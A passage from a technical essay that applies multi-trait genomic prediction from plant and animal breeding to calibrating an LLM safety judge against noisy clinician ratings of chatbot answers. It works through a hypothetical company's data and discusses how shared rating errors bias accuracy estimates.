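If the judge then scores A and B, also at +2 and −1, the best weights are 0.27 for the rating and 0.31 for the score (the earlier 0.43 and 0.48, rescaled because true harm now has a variance of 0.4 instead of 1). The predictions for A and B move farther from zero, to 1.155 and −0.577, because an extreme rating is more credible when an independent measurement supports it. The prediction for C rises to 0.81, although nobody has measured anything about C yet.

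### When the new item has a proxy score as well

Finally, the judge scores C itself and finds it average (0). Going by A and B, the model would have put C's judge score at 1.30. Runcie and Cheng's prediction equation for this setting adds a correction for such a surprise:

*û*ₙ₁ = *K*ₙₒ*K*ₒₒ⁻¹*û*ₒ₁ + *g*₁₂*S*(*g*₂₂*S* + *r*₂₂*I*)⁻¹(*y*ₙ₂ − *μ*₂ − *K*ₙₒ*K*ₒₒ⁻¹*û*ₒ₂)

where *S* = *K*ₙₙ − *K*ₙₒ*K*ₒₒ⁻¹*K*ₒₙ

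Trait 1 is the expert label and trait 2 is the proxy. The first term is the prediction from similar items, 0.81. The last bracket is the surprise, 0 − 1.30 = −1.30. *S* is the part of the new items' true variation that the training items cannot account for, here 1 − 0.8² − 0.2² = 0.32. The weight on the surprise is therefore 0.42 × 0.32 / (0.9 × 0.32 + 0.1) ≈ 0.35, which lowers the prediction by 0.45, from 0.81 to 0.36.

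| Records in use | Predicted harm of C | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician's ratings of A and B | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| The same, plus judge scores for A and B | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| The same, plus the judge score for C | 0.36 | 0.73 |

Records on A provide information only about what C has in common with A. If C leaves out the sentence that made A dangerous, further work on A will not show this. The judge has read C, so its score carries direct information about C's true value, including the part that no similar answer shares. In the equation, if C were a copy of A, *S* would be zero and the new score would change nothing. If C resembled nothing in the labelled sample, *S* would be 1 and the equation would reduce to a simple regression on the judge score, with a weight of 0.42.

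Breeders call the setting CV1 when the new item has no proxy score and CV2 when it has one. The names come from cross-validation schemes for field trials in several environments. In CV1 the proxy can only improve the estimates for the training items, so it adds nothing if their expert labels are already free of error. The invented company is in CV2 because its judge has scored the whole pool. It would be in CV1 if its proxy were instead a set of lay ratings covering only the 200 labelled answers.

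The shared error *r*₁₂ does not appear in the CV2 equation, since C has no clinician's rating whose error could overlap with the judge's. Here the mixed model improves on a plain regression of ratings on judge scores, whose slope reflects *g*₁₂ + *r*₁₂ together. (Shared error does return when the company checks its predictions against noisy ratings, a problem for a later section.)

Runcie and Cheng's equation first fits the training data and then corrects for the new scores. They say this is slightly less accurate than fitting everything at once, but it lets a breeding programme train the model before it has any data on the new lines. For answer C, both methods give the same result to two decimal places.

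### Features with effects of their own

*G* ⊗ *K* relies on the strong assumption that the traits correlate in the same way regardless of what makes two items similar. For example, including a hotline number in an answer might raise the judge's rating but not affect clinicians' ratings, while mentioning a lethal method might lower both. A single *G* has to average over these two cases.

Bayesian marker models relax this. A marker is a position in the DNA where individuals differ, and Hayashi and Iwata (2013), in *A Bayesian method and its variational approximation*, write an individual's records on all traits as

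*y*ᵢ = averages + Σₗ *γ*ₗ *x*ᵢₗ *g*ₗ + *e*ᵢ

Here *x*ᵢₗ is −1, 0 or 1 depending on individual *i*'s genotype at marker *l*, and *g*ₗ lists the marker's effects on every trait. Each marker has its own covariance matrix for these effects, so one marker can affect two traits in the same direction while another affects them in opposite directions. The indicator *γ*ₗ is 0 for markers with no effect, and the breeder either sets the prior probability of a zero or estimates it from the data. If some individuals lack a record for one trait, the method uses the error covariances to fill in the missing error from their errors on the other traits.

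Calus and Veerkamp (2011), in *Accuracy of multi-trait genomic selection using different methods*, compared three models of increasing flexibility on simulated populations. The first used all the markers to build a relationship matrix, as in *G* ⊗ *K*. The second estimated an effect for every marker, assuming that all the effects came from one distribution. The third used two distributions, one for markers near a gene that affects the traits and one for the rest. Its prior assumed 100 such genes, although the simulation contained 200. The third model was still the most accurate for animals without records of their own, but its advantage over the second was often not significant.

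These models assume that the markers cover the genes that affect the traits, and the versions with a switch also assume that many markers have little or no effect. Hayashi and Iwata's version uses one switch per marker for all traits, so a marker enters the model for every trait or for none. This may be one reason why, under some prior settings, their joint analysis was less accurate than a separate analysis at predicting a noisy trait that was uncorrelated with the others.

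For chatbot answers, the markers would be features of the text, such as a hotline number. Nobody seems to have tried a multi-trait marker model on such answers, but *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) uses a simpler, related method. It predicts human ratings from a language model's underlying score and a set of covariates, each of which can shift the model's score relative to the human one. The method treats every output separately and has no counterpart to *K*.

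### The same mathematics under other names

Geostatisticians call the method co-kriging when the items are places and similarity depends on the distance between them. In machine learning it is called a multi-output or multi-task Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, in which a kernel sets how strongly the function's values at two inputs vary together. *Modelling Annotator Bias with Multi-task Gaussian Processes* (Cohn and Specia, 2013) handles several outputs by multiplying a kernel for the inputs by a matrix *B* for the outputs. *A Machine Learning approach to Risk Minimisation in Electricity Markets* (2019) writes the result as *B* ⊗ *K*, which is the same as *G* ⊗ *K* with *B* in place of *G*.

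A more general form, the linear model of coregionalisation, makes each output a weighted sum of several hidden functions plus noise. *Scalable Multi-Task Gaussian Processes with Neural Embedding of Coregionalization* (2021) gives it as

*y*ᶜ(*x*) = Σ_q *a*_qᶜ *f*_q(*x*) + *ε*ᶜ

where *c* is the output and the weights *a* determine how much of each hidden function *f* it contains. Each hidden function can have its own kernel. One might vary with the topic of an answer and another with its tone, and the judge could lean on tone more heavily than clinicians do. This relaxes the single *G* in a different way from marker models.

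Breeders and Gaussian process users differ in two ways that matter for safety ratings. Breeders usually take *K* as given, whereas Gaussian process users fit the kernel to the data. Cohn and Specia, for instance, estimated a separate length scale for each of 17 text features, which determines how fast the predicted rating changes with that feature. They also gave each output independent noise, as the coregionalisation model does, which in breeders' terms means assuming that the off-diagonal entries of *R* are zero. If the outputs share error, such a model will tend to attribute it to *B* and so overstate how informative the judge is.

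### Hundreds of proxies

Some applications have dozens or hundreds of proxies. A company might ask its judge fifty questions about each answer, and wheat breeders photograph their plots at dozens of wavelengths on several dates. One of Melsen and colleagues' datasets has 620 such measurements per plot. With 800 proxies and one focal trait, *G* and *R* would each have 321,201 distinct entries to estimate. According to Melsen and colleagues, restricted maximum likelihood becomes impractical beyond five to ten traits.

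Their own method assumes that the proxies are noisy readings of a few hidden factors. Using varieties grown in several plots, it estimates *G* for the proxies from differences between varieties, after subtracting the part due to noise, and *R* from differences between plots of the same variety. It then drops proxies that nearly duplicate another and shrinks the remaining correlations towards zero, using cross-validation to choose the amount. It uses as many factors as the genetic correlation matrix has eigenvalues above (1 + √(*p*/*n*))², which is about the largest eigenvalue that pure noise would produce with *p* proxies and *n* varieties. Finally, it fits the factors, scores every variety on them, and adds those that help predict the focal trait to the mixed model as ordinary traits.

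Because the factors come from the genetic part alone, shared error among the proxies should not distort them. Melsen and colleagues checked this by simulating 800 proxies in which some of the errors had a common cause. Their method's accuracy barely changed, while an alternative that first regressed the focal trait's recorded values on the proxies became much less accurate. MegaLMM, which also uses factors but extracts them from the recorded values of all traits, including the focal one, became slightly more accurate. Neural networks predicted worse than the single-trait model throughout, although Melsen and colleagues concede that better tuning might have helped.

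A regularised index is simpler. Its ridge form adds a constant *λ* to the diagonal of *P*, so the weights solve (*P* + *λI*)*b* = *c*. This stabilises *P*, pulls the weights towards zero, and keeps near-duplicate proxies from getting very large weights of opposite sign. The index still depends on good estimates of *c*, the covariances with the true value.

*PRISM* (2026) applies ridge regression to language-model judges. It scores each output under a baseline prompt and several altered prompts, then uses human scores to learn how to correct the judge's score from the way it changes across prompts. After that, new outputs need only judge scores. In breeding terms, this is a regularised index in the CV2 setting, and it works on AI outputs. But it is fitted to predict the recorded human score, so its weights also reflect errors that the human and judge scores share.

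### Too few labels for a joint model

A single-trait model requires estimating two variances. A joint model requires estimating all the distinct entries of *G* and *R*, which number six for two traits, 12 for three and 110 for ten. Errors in these estimates can make a joint model worse than a single-trait one, as they did in Runcie and Cheng's simulations. In the CV2 equation, the correction for a surprising proxy score is proportional to *g*₁₂, so if the true *g*₁₂ is zero, any nonzero estimate adds the proxy's variation to the prediction as noise.

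Even a dataset with more labels than the invented company has may be too small for these methods. Calus and Veerkamp had 750 records per trait in one scenario, and some of their joint models lost up to 0.02 in accuracy on one trait when the true correlation was 0.25. Runcie and Cheng could not estimate *G* and *R* well when they split their wheat lines into halves of about 400. A *G* calculated from differences between and within varieties can also imply a negative variance for some combination of traits. When this happens, Melsen and colleagues replace it with the nearest matrix that does not.

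Researchers who calibrate AI judges face the same trade-off. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) points out that each extra judge may add information but also requires labels to fit its weight and check that it helps. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared a linear correction of judge scores with a more flexible one based on a neural network. With 100 human-scored examples, the two had the same average error per item, but the linear correction reproduced the distribution of human scores better. With 1,500, the flexible correction did better on every measure. The invented company's 200 labels are near the lower end of that range.

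One remedy is to give *G* fewer free entries. Cohn and Specia tried a matrix with a single adjustable number *a*, under which any two raters have a true correlation of 1/(1 + *a*). A version with a separate number for each rater did no better on ratings by three translators. A common correlation is plausible for three professionals who do the same job, but it would be a poor assumption for a panel of two clinicians, a lay rater and a judge model, because the two clinicians' ratings are presumably the most alike.

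### Fitting the model to chatbot answers

For the invented company, the pieces would be these:

| Piece of the model | Counterpart |
|---|---|
| Items | The 10,000 answers, each with the message it replies to |
| Traits | Clinician ratings, lay ratings and judge scores |
| *K* | Similarity between answers, from text embeddings |
| *G* | True variance of each kind of rating, and how the true values go together |
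| *R* | Noise in each kind of rating, and shared error |

A text embedding is a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a text so that similar texts get similar lists. It is the weakest part of the analogy with breeding. A breeder's *K* is based on inheritance, since full siblings share about half their genes and genes affect yield, but no comparable law connects the wording of an answer to its harm.

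Two answers may be the same except that one states a dangerous dose. Their embeddings will be almost identical, so *K* will imply that their true harm is almost identical too. If a clinician and a judge both notice the dose, but each has scored each answer only once, the model can only attribute their agreement to *R*, which treats a real danger as shared error. The company could add a third term, beside *G* ⊗ *K* and *R* ⊗ *I*, for true differences specific to one answer. It would then need second ratings of at least some answers to separate that term from noise. Even second ratings cannot expose a mistake that every rater makes about the same answer.

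Evidence on embeddings is mixed. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used a Gaussian process to estimate how often an AI model's safety verdicts departed from human labels. With unmodified embeddings and labels for 1% of the items, the estimate was off by 0.178 on DICES, a set of human-rated chatbot conversations, compared with 0.100 for random sampling. On a set of online comments, it was slightly better than random sampling (0.048 against 0.053). One per cent of DICES is only three or four conversations, so the DICES result is weak evidence of what 200 labels could achieve. Using similarities calculated from other AI models' results on the same items reduced the error on DICES to 0.067, but a new chatbot answer has no such results to draw on. Poorly matched source models could also raise the error up to a hundredfold.

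Two papers on other kinds of text rating each use part of this scheme. *Multimodal Item Scoring for Natural Language Recommendation via Gaussian Process Regression* (2025) fits a Gaussian process on embeddings to a language model's judgments of a few passages and uses it to score the rest, but it predicts only one trait. *LLM-Rubric* (2025) uses a language model's answers to a rubric to predict how each human rater would score a text. It treats raters as different, related traits, much as this scheme would, but does not rely on similarity between the texts.

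The closest published test of the whole model is Cohn and Specia's, on machine translations. Their items were English sentences that software had translated into Spanish, their traits were three professional translators' ratings of how much correction each sentence needed, and their similarities came from the 17 text features. On a five-point scale, the joint model's average error was 0.697, against 0.706 for separate models of each translator and 0.725 for a model that ignored who had given the rating. The gain was small, but the joint model also needed far fewer labels. With 500 sentences rated once each, its error was 0.708, nearly as low as with all 1,832 sentences rated three times. When predicting how long eight translators took to correct sentences, the joint model cut the error by about 5%, and by about 10% when it also accounted for the translation system and the source sentence.

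No published study appears to have fitted this model to clinician, lay and judge ratings of the same chatbot answers. The translation results support only part of the case for doing so. The three translators did the same task as equals, and none was a cheaper substitute for another. The model also predicted their ratings of new sentences without seeing anyone else's ratings of those sentences (the CV1 setting), whereas the company's judge has already scored every answer in the pool.

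## Accuracy gains measured in plant and animal breeding

If the reliabilities and correlations are known, the formulas predict when a proxy should help. Breeders have also measured the gain directly, by comparing predictions of a target trait made with and without a correlated trait. In a simulation they can calculate accuracy exactly, because they generated the true values. In field data the true values are unknown, so breeders usually report the correlation between predictions and recorded values, which many call predictive ability. Noise in the records lowers this figure, and errors that the proxy shares with the target's records can raise it. The measured gains range from nothing to several times the original accuracy.

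### Noisy targets and reliable proxies

Jia and Jannink (2012), in *Multiple-Trait Genomic Selection Methods Increase Genetic Value Prediction Accuracy*, compared joint and single-trait models on simulated and real traits. Prediction accuracy for a trait with low heritability rose significantly when the model also included a correlated trait with high heritability. Jia's conference slides from earlier that year, *Multiple Trait Genomic Selection (MT-GS) via Multivariate Bayesian Modeling in Plant Breeding* (2012), give some of the numbers. They report a simulation of 500 individuals with 2,000 markers and two traits with a true correlation of 0.5, repeated 24 times. A joint model predicted a trait with a heritability of 0.1 with an accuracy of 0.51 when the other trait's heritability was also 0.1, 0.64 when it was 0.5, and 0.67 when it was 0.8, so most of the gain came from the increase from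 0.1 to 0.5.

Calus and Veerkamp also found that the noisier trait gets most of the benefit. Their two traits had heritabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, which are high because each record represented a bull's average over about 100 daughters. When every training animal had records for both traits, the joint models left accuracy almost unchanged for the trait with heritability 0.9. They raised accuracy for the other trait by up to 0.06 when the true correlation was 0.75.

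A more recent simulation seems to contradict this. In *Comparative Study of Single-Trait and Multi-Trait Genomic Prediction Models*, Tang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) simulated pairs of traits from the genotypes of 5,000 pigs and gave both traits in a pair the same heritability. With 4,500 training animals, the joint model improved squared accuracy by 2.1 to 4.1% at a heritability of 0.5, depending on the true correlation between the traits. At a heritability of 0.1, where the traits were noisiest, the improvement was only 0.3 to 0.4%, even with a true correlation as high as 0.8.

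But in these pairs the proxy was always as noisy as the target, so a higher heritability also meant a better proxy. When Tang and colleagues paired traits with different heritabilities, the noisier trait gained up to 6.2% and the other up to 2.7%. In the same simulations, the joint model sometimes failed to converge when heritability and true correlation were both low.

Joint models do not always improve accuracy, even when heritabilities are favourable. *Inclusion of Dominance Effects in the Multivariate GBLUP Model* (2016) reports no gain for two maize traits with heritabilities of 0.3, although they were moderately correlated with the other traits in the model, some of which had heritabilities of 0.7. This result was unexpected, and the paper's other comparisons also showed no clear advantage for joint models.

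### Few records of the target

The gain can be much larger when the target has few records. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2014), in *Comparison of single-trait and multiple-trait genomic prediction models*, simulated 3,000 training bulls and two traits with heritabilities of 0.3 and 0.05, a true correlation of 0.5 and no error correlation. They then deleted 90% of the training records for one trait, which left 300, and predicted young bulls that had no records at all. These are the accuracies (the square roots of the published reliabilities):

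| Target trait | Training records for the target | Single-trait model | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heritability 0.3 | 3,000 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Heritability 0.3 | 300 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Heritability 0.05 | 3,000 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Heritability 0.05 | 300 | 0.58 | 0.74 |

When all the bulls had complete records, the joint model made no significant difference to accuracy. When only 300 had records of the trait being predicted, it improved accuracy for both traits, even the one with a much noisier proxy. The other 2,700 bulls still had proxy records, which gave the model information about the genes that the two traits share.

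The invented company's data also have few labels and many judge scores, but two differences limit the comparison. The simulated bulls' records summarised the performance of many female relatives, so their reliability was 0.79 even for the noisier trait, about twice that of one clinician's rating. The gain also depended on a *K* based on inheritance instead of text embeddings.

Jia's slides show a smaller effect when fewer records were missing. Each trait had records for 300 of the 600 simulated training individuals. The joint model raised accuracy from 0.41 to 0.50 for the trait with a heritability of 0.1, and from 0.71 to 0.73 for the trait with 0.5. Field data on wheat fit the pattern. In *Multienvironment and Multitrait Genomic Selection Models in Unbalanced Early-Generation Wheat Yield Trials*, Ward, Brown-Guedira and colleagues found joint and single-trait models equivalent for entirely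 new lines. For lines with a few records, the joint models gained up to 9.6% on traits with low heritability.

### True correlation and observed correlation

Laboratory tests of wheat flour quality need 2 to 4 kg of grain per line, whereas a near-infrared scanner can predict quality from the light reflected by 100 grams of whole grain. *Improved multi-trait prediction of wheat end-product quality traits by integrating NIR-predicted phenotypes* (Azizinia, Mullan and colleagues, 2023) combined laboratory results for 1,400 to 1,900 lines, depending on the trait, with near-infrared predictions for about 27,000. Adding the near-infrared data raised accuracy by 30% over single-trait models. The joint model was most accurate for traits where the scanner's prediction had a high true correlation with the laboratory result.

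The gain almost vanished when Azizinia and colleagues trained the models on earlier years and predicted later ones. The last two columns of this table give the average results of that test.

| Quality trait | True correlation | Observed correlation | Later years, single-trait model | Later years, joint model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Water absorption | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
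| Hardness | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Flour yield | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Protein | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Flour swelling volume | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

This may be partly because the joint model had few extra proxy records to learn from. Nearly all the near-infrared data came from 2018 and 2019. The model that predicted 2016 had only about 315 lines with such data, and the model for 2017 about 560. Even so, a company that trains on one version of its chatbot and predicts the next should expect a smaller gain than it would measure on a random split of old data.

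Protein had by far the highest observed correlation, at 0.85, but a true correlation of only 0.50. With a heritability of 0.40 for the laboratory measurement, the genetic part can contribute at most 0.50 × √0.40 ≈ 0.32 to the observed correlation under the formula for correlated errors. The remaining 0.53 or more must come from non-genetic causes that affected both measurements, such as differences in soil nitrogen. When Azizinia and colleagues added near-infrared data only for lines that also had laboratory results, predictions improved for four of the six traits and stayed about the same for colour, but got worse for protein, whose proxy would have been the first choice based on observed correlation.

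Livestock studies also link the gain to the true correlation between traits. In *Marker Density and Models to Improve the Accuracy of Genomic Selection* (2024), a study of meat rabbits, two-trait models raised accuracy from 0.28 to 0.44 for one growth trait and from 0.05 to 0.30 for one slaughter trait. The improvement was almost proportional to the true correlation. The sixfold rise for the slaughter trait overstates the gain, because the single-trait model had predicted almost nothing. In Polish Holstein cattle, where most true correlations between milk traits were weak, *Multi-Trait Single-Step Genomic Prediction for Milk Yield and Milk Components* (2023) reports a negligible difference.

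A very high true correlation can also mean that the proxy is nearly the same as the target. Colombi, Bonifazi and colleagues (2025), in *Multi‐Breed Genomic Predictions for Average Daily Gain*, predicted how fast young Italian beef bulls grew during a six-month test. Adding muscularity and weight at one year improved accuracy, and the true correlation between growth and weight was 0.94 to 0.96 in the marker-based models. But the one-year weighing takes place at the end of the test and largely determines the growth figure, so this gain gives little idea of what an independent proxy would add.

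### Measuring the proxy on the candidate itself

Breeders use the word "candidates" for the plants or animals whose traits they want to predict. In Calus and Veerkamp's first scenario, every candidate had records for both traits or for neither. In the second, 500 animals had records for both traits, 250 had records only for the indicator (the trait with a heritability of 0.9), and 250 had records only for the target (the trait with a heritability of 0.6). Two later generations had no records. The table gives the largest gains in accuracy for the target from replacing a single-trait model with a joint one, averaged over 25 simulated datasets.

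| True correlation | No records, marker models | Indicator recorded, marker models | Indicator recorded, pedigree only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

At a true correlation of 0.25, an animal's own indicator record was almost useless. The record gave the largest gains at 0.75, especially without marker data, because a pedigree provides less information about an individual animal than markers do, so the indicator adds more.

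If a breeder can afford to genotype the candidates or record the indicator, but not both, the better choice depends on the true correlation. Calus and Veerkamp compared animals that had an indicator record but only a pedigree with animals that had marker data but no records. Genotyping gave higher accuracy at true correlations of 0.25 and 0.54, while recording the indicator gave higher accuracy at 0.75. They put the crossover at about 0.5, although in these results it falls between 0.54 and 0.75. The genotyped animals were also a generation further from those with complete records, so the crossover might have been higher still if both groups had come from the same generation. A noisier indicator should also raise it, and Calus and Veerkamp warn against applying their figure where heritabilities are much lower.

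The invented company doesn't have to choose between embeddings and judge scores, since both are cheap. In the simulation, genotyping candidates that already had an indicator record raised accuracy by about 0.03 when the correlation was high.

In field trials, Fernandes and colleagues (2018) predicted the yield of biomass sorghum, a crop grown for its stalks and leaves. Multi-trait prediction did not improve accuracy when correlated traits were measured only on the training plants. Also measuring plant height on the candidates, the plants whose yield was being predicted, raised accuracy by up to 50%.

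*Economical optimization of a breeding scheme by selective phenotyping* (Ben-Sadoun, Rincent and colleagues, 2020) reports the same result in French bread wheat. The target was a baking score out of 300, the sum of marks for dough, crust and crumb, which cost €150 per line to measure. The proxy was dough strength, measured for €20 by a machine that tests how the dough stretches. The two had an observed correlation of 0.45 across lines. A single dough-strength test was also more repeatable (0.66) than a single baking test (0.40).

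With 398 lines and random splits, the single-trait model had a predictive ability of 0.38 for the baking score. Adding dough strength for the training lines alone did not improve predictive ability, but adding it for the candidates too raised predictive ability by 0.15. In a harder test, models trained on lines grown up to 2013 predicted lines grown from 2014 to 2016. Predictive ability stayed below 0.22 without dough measurements for the candidates and reached 0.41 with them. If the dough and baking tests used grain from the same plots, part of these gains may come from shared error, since unusual soil in a plot could shift both results.

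Other results from the same wheat lines fit the simulations. When Ben-Sadoun and colleagues instead used the baking score to help predict dough strength, the gain fell to 0.10, as expected with a steadier target and a noisier proxy. Testing each line in two environments instead of one raised predictive ability by 0.11 for the single-trait model but by only 0.07 for the model that also used the candidates' dough strength, so the proxy's advantage shrank as the records improved. When dough strength was measured on all the training lines, the joint model nearly matched the single-trait model while using half as many baking tests, which cut the testing budget by about a third.

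A measurement can help predict the proxy without helping to predict the target. Ben-Sadoun and colleagues had markers for the genes of glutenin, a protein that makes dough elastic. These markers explained 31% of the variation in dough strength but only 8% of the variation in the baking score. In a subset of 200 lines, adding them to the single-trait model raised its predictive ability for dough strength from 0.49 to 0.55, but its predictive ability for the baking score stayed at 0.28. Similarly, if a company chose features of its chatbot's answers by how well they predicted the judge's score, those features might do little to predict the expert labels.

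Ben-Sadoun and colleagues list earlier studies in soybean, rye, maize, wheat and sorghum that found no accuracy gain for candidates with no records of their own. Guo and colleagues simulated large gains for such candidates, but only after most of the target trait's training records had been deleted, so the two sets of results do not conflict.

Large accuracy gains appear repeatedly when the target is noisy, the proxy is reliable, the true correlation between them is high, the target has few records, and the candidates themselves have proxy scores. The studies rarely vary one condition at a time, so their results can't be used to rank the five by importance. On its assumed figures, the invented company clearly meets four of the conditions. It may also meet the fifth, a high true correlation, but a real company would have to estimate that correlation.

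## Testing a prediction when the expert label is itself noisy

A company that wants to know how accurate its judge is has to test it, but nobody ever observes the true harm of an answer. It can only compare predictions with clinicians' ratings, and in the invented case one rating has a reliability of 0.4. Let *û* be the prediction, *y* the rating, *e* the rating's error and *h* the square root of its reliability. Then

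correlation of *û* with *y* = accuracy × *h* + cov(*û*, *e*) / (sd(*û*) × sd(*y*))

If the prediction is uncorrelated with the rating's error, the last term is zero and dividing the correlation by *h* gives the accuracy. Breeders do this routinely, for example in *Genetic dissection of grain yield and correlated proxy traits under suboptimal conditions*. If the judge's and clinician's errors are correlated, the last term is not zero and the division gives the wrong accuracy. With an error correlation of +0.5, the company would again estimate the invented judge's accuracy as 0.86 instead of 0.66. With −0.5, it would estimate 0.47.

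Cross-validation does not remove the bias from shared error, even when it is done without the usual mistakes. In cross-validation, the company fits its model to some of the 200 labelled answers, predicts the rest, and repeats this with other splits. Runcie and Cheng list mistakes that breeders can make, such as putting siblings on both sides of the split when the real targets will have no siblings in the training data, or choosing features with the full dataset before splitting it. The company would be making equivalent mistakes if it put near-identical answers on both sides or tuned the judge prompt on all 200 labels.

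### The wheat simulations

Runcie and Cheng measured this bias with simulated traits, whose true values they knew. They generated values for a focal and a secondary trait from the genetic relationships among 803 real wheat lines. The focal trait had a heritability of 0.2 in the results they present. At 0.6 the pattern was similar, with higher accuracy throughout. The secondary trait had a heritability of 0.2 or 0.6, the true correlation was 0, 0.3 or 0.6, and the error correlation took seven values from −0.6 to 0.6. They simulated each of these 42 combinations 500 times.

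Each simulation used 90% of the lines for training and predicted the other 10% with a single-trait model, a joint model that had no records for the test lines (CV1), and a joint model that had the test lines' secondary trait records (CV2). True accuracy was about 0.4 to 0.6. CV2 was far more accurate than the others when the true correlation was high, regardless of the error correlation.

They then scored the same predictions against the recorded focal trait, as a breeder would have to. This worked for choosing between the single-trait model and CV1. For CV2, it overstated accuracy when the true and error correlations were both large and had the same sign, and badly understated it when they had opposite signs. When the signs were opposite, CV2 could look worse than the single-trait model even though it was better, and a breeder relying on the scores would have picked the better model less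 than 10% of the time.

For example, suppose that genes for tall plants also raise yield, but a wet corner of the field makes plants taller and lowers their yield. For a line grown in that corner, the model predicts too much yield because the plants are tall, while the recorded yield is lower than the line's genes would normally give. The gap between the prediction and the record is then larger than the prediction's real error. If the wet corner instead raised both height and yield, the prediction and the record would both be too high, and their shared error would be counted as agreement.

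Runcie and Cheng also scored the predictions against genetic values estimated from all the data, including the test lines. This greatly overstated every method's accuracy, and CV2's most of all. A company would make the same mistake if it combined ratings and judge scores into a best estimate of harm and then tested the judge against that estimate. The bias affects any method that uses the secondary trait of the test items, including neural networks, so a more flexible model would not help.

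The bias does not matter when the recorded value is the target, as when doctors want to know whether a patient will get a disease. Likewise, a company that only wanted to forecast its own clinicians' ratings could test predictions against those ratings without correction.

### Three remedies

Runcie and Cheng's parametric remedy comes from index theory. The accuracy of a prediction equals its true correlation with the target trait multiplied by the square root of the prediction's heritability. The breeder can estimate both by treating the predictions as a new trait and modeling them jointly with the test lines' records of the target trait. This requires many test lines, so Runcie and Cheng trained on half of the lines and tested on the other half. The estimates were less biased than before, but they were still too low when the true and error correlations had opposite signs, because halves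 of about 400 lines gave poor estimates of *G* and *R*. In those cases the better model scored higher less than half the time. The remedy also relies on the same assumptions as the prediction model, so it may not reveal errors in them.

*Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) describes a similar measure for automated graders of school work, the proportional reduction in mean squared error. It is 1 minus the ratio of the grader's mean squared error, measured against estimated true scores, to the variance of true scores. It requires more than one human score for at least some answers. Because the true scores are estimated from human scores, the measure can mislead if the grader shares errors with the human scorers.

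The second remedy subtracts an estimate of the bias. If the answers are unrelated to one another and the judge score has a variance of 1, the bias in the correlation is

*g*₁₂ × *r*₁₂ / (sd(*û*) × sd(*y*))

where *g*₁₂ is the covariance between the true values and *r*₁₂ the covariance between the errors. The product is positive when the two have the same sign and negative when they don't, which is the pattern in the simulations. In the invented case with an error correlation of +0.5, *g*₁₂ is 0.42, *r*₁₂ is 0.12, the prediction is 0.42 times the judge score, and the bias is 0.12. Subtracting it from the observed correlation of 0.54 leaves 0.42, and dividing by 0.63 gives the correct accuracy of 0.66.

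This was the most reliable remedy in the simulations. The better model rarely won less than half the time, and the error correlation made little difference. Errors in the estimates of *G* and *R* made the corrected accuracies somewhat too high, but with the true matrices the correction was nearly perfect. The company would have difficulty finding *r*₁₂, because with one rating and one score per answer, it could only infer it from the similarity between answers, which is the least secure part of the model.

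The third remedy, CV2*, changes the test data. Breeders can grow the same inbred wheat line in several plots, so Runcie and Cheng measured the secondary trait in some plots and the focal trait in others, which made the errors in the two traits independent. The estimates were far more accurate than the uncorrected ones, though slightly low because each record used half as many plots. Choosing a model this way worked almost as well as using the bias correction. For a fair comparison, the breeder must score the single-trait and joint models against the same plots.

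Animal breeders rarely have clones, so Runcie and Cheng also tried using the closest available relative of each test line instead. The average relatedness between the two was only 0.38, and the test consistently ranked the wrong model higher unless the true and error correlations had opposite signs. The relatives were too distant to provide any information about the test line beyond what the training lines already gave.

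### A second clinician in place of a clone

Having a second clinician rate the same chatbot answer is the equivalent of measuring a clone in breeding, and it is easier to do. The company therefore doesn't need to test its judge on similar answers, and the poor results with relatives are a good reason not to. Runcie and Cheng tested CV2* only on simulated breeding data, and nobody appears to have tried it on AI outputs.

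The second clinician matters because the judge and the first clinician can agree more closely without their ratings becoming more valid. Suppose an answer leaves out the crisis line but apologises at length for not being able to do more. If the apology makes both of them rate the answer as safer, their agreement rises even though the answer is just as dangerous. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that apologetic wording sways language models that judge safety. People have similar weaknesses. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), crowdworkers were less likely to notice factual errors in assertively worded answers.

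Shared error can also make a company choose the wrong judge. Suppose the invented judge has an accuracy of 0.66 and its errors correlate at +0.5 with the first clinician's. A rival judge has the same reliability, a true correlation of 0.8, an accuracy of 0.76 and independent errors. The invented judge would correlate at 0.54 with the first clinician's ratings and the rival at 0.48, so the worse judge would look better. If a second clinician who does not share the error rated the answers, the correlations would be 0.42 for the invented judge and 0.48 for the rival. With only 200 answers, sampling error could easily hide or reverse a difference of 0.06, so the company would need more double ratings to choose between judges this close.

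Medical tests have the same problem with yes-or-no results. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example in which 20 of 100 patients have typhoid and the reference test detects only 10 of them. A new test truly detects 80% of cases. If its misses are unrelated to the reference test's, it detects eight of those 10, and its apparent sensitivity is the correct 80%. If the two tests' errors among the sick correlate at 0.4, its apparent sensitivity is 96%. This happens because the reference test finds the cases that are also easy for the new test, and the 10 patients the reference test misses count as healthy. A judge that missed the same dangerous answers as the clinicians would also seem more accurate than it is.

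Independent mistakes by the clinician make a judge look worse than it is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are dangerous, and a clinician flags 80 of them plus 90 safe ones. A judge that flags 70% of dangerous answers and 5% of safe ones would flag only 36% of the 170 answers the clinician flagged. According to *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), the judge's real rates can be recovered from known human error rates if the judge's and the human's errors are independent among answers with the same true label. This doesn't work when the two tend to make the same mistakes. In the simulations of *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, every correction method performed poorly when the new test and the reference tended to err on the same cases.

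How much a second clinician helps depends on the cause of the shared error:

| Cause of the shared error | What the second clinician does differently | Does the shared error go away? |
|---|---|---|
| The first clinician saw the judge's score | Rates without seeing it | Yes |
| The transcript had lost a line | Reads the original log | Yes |
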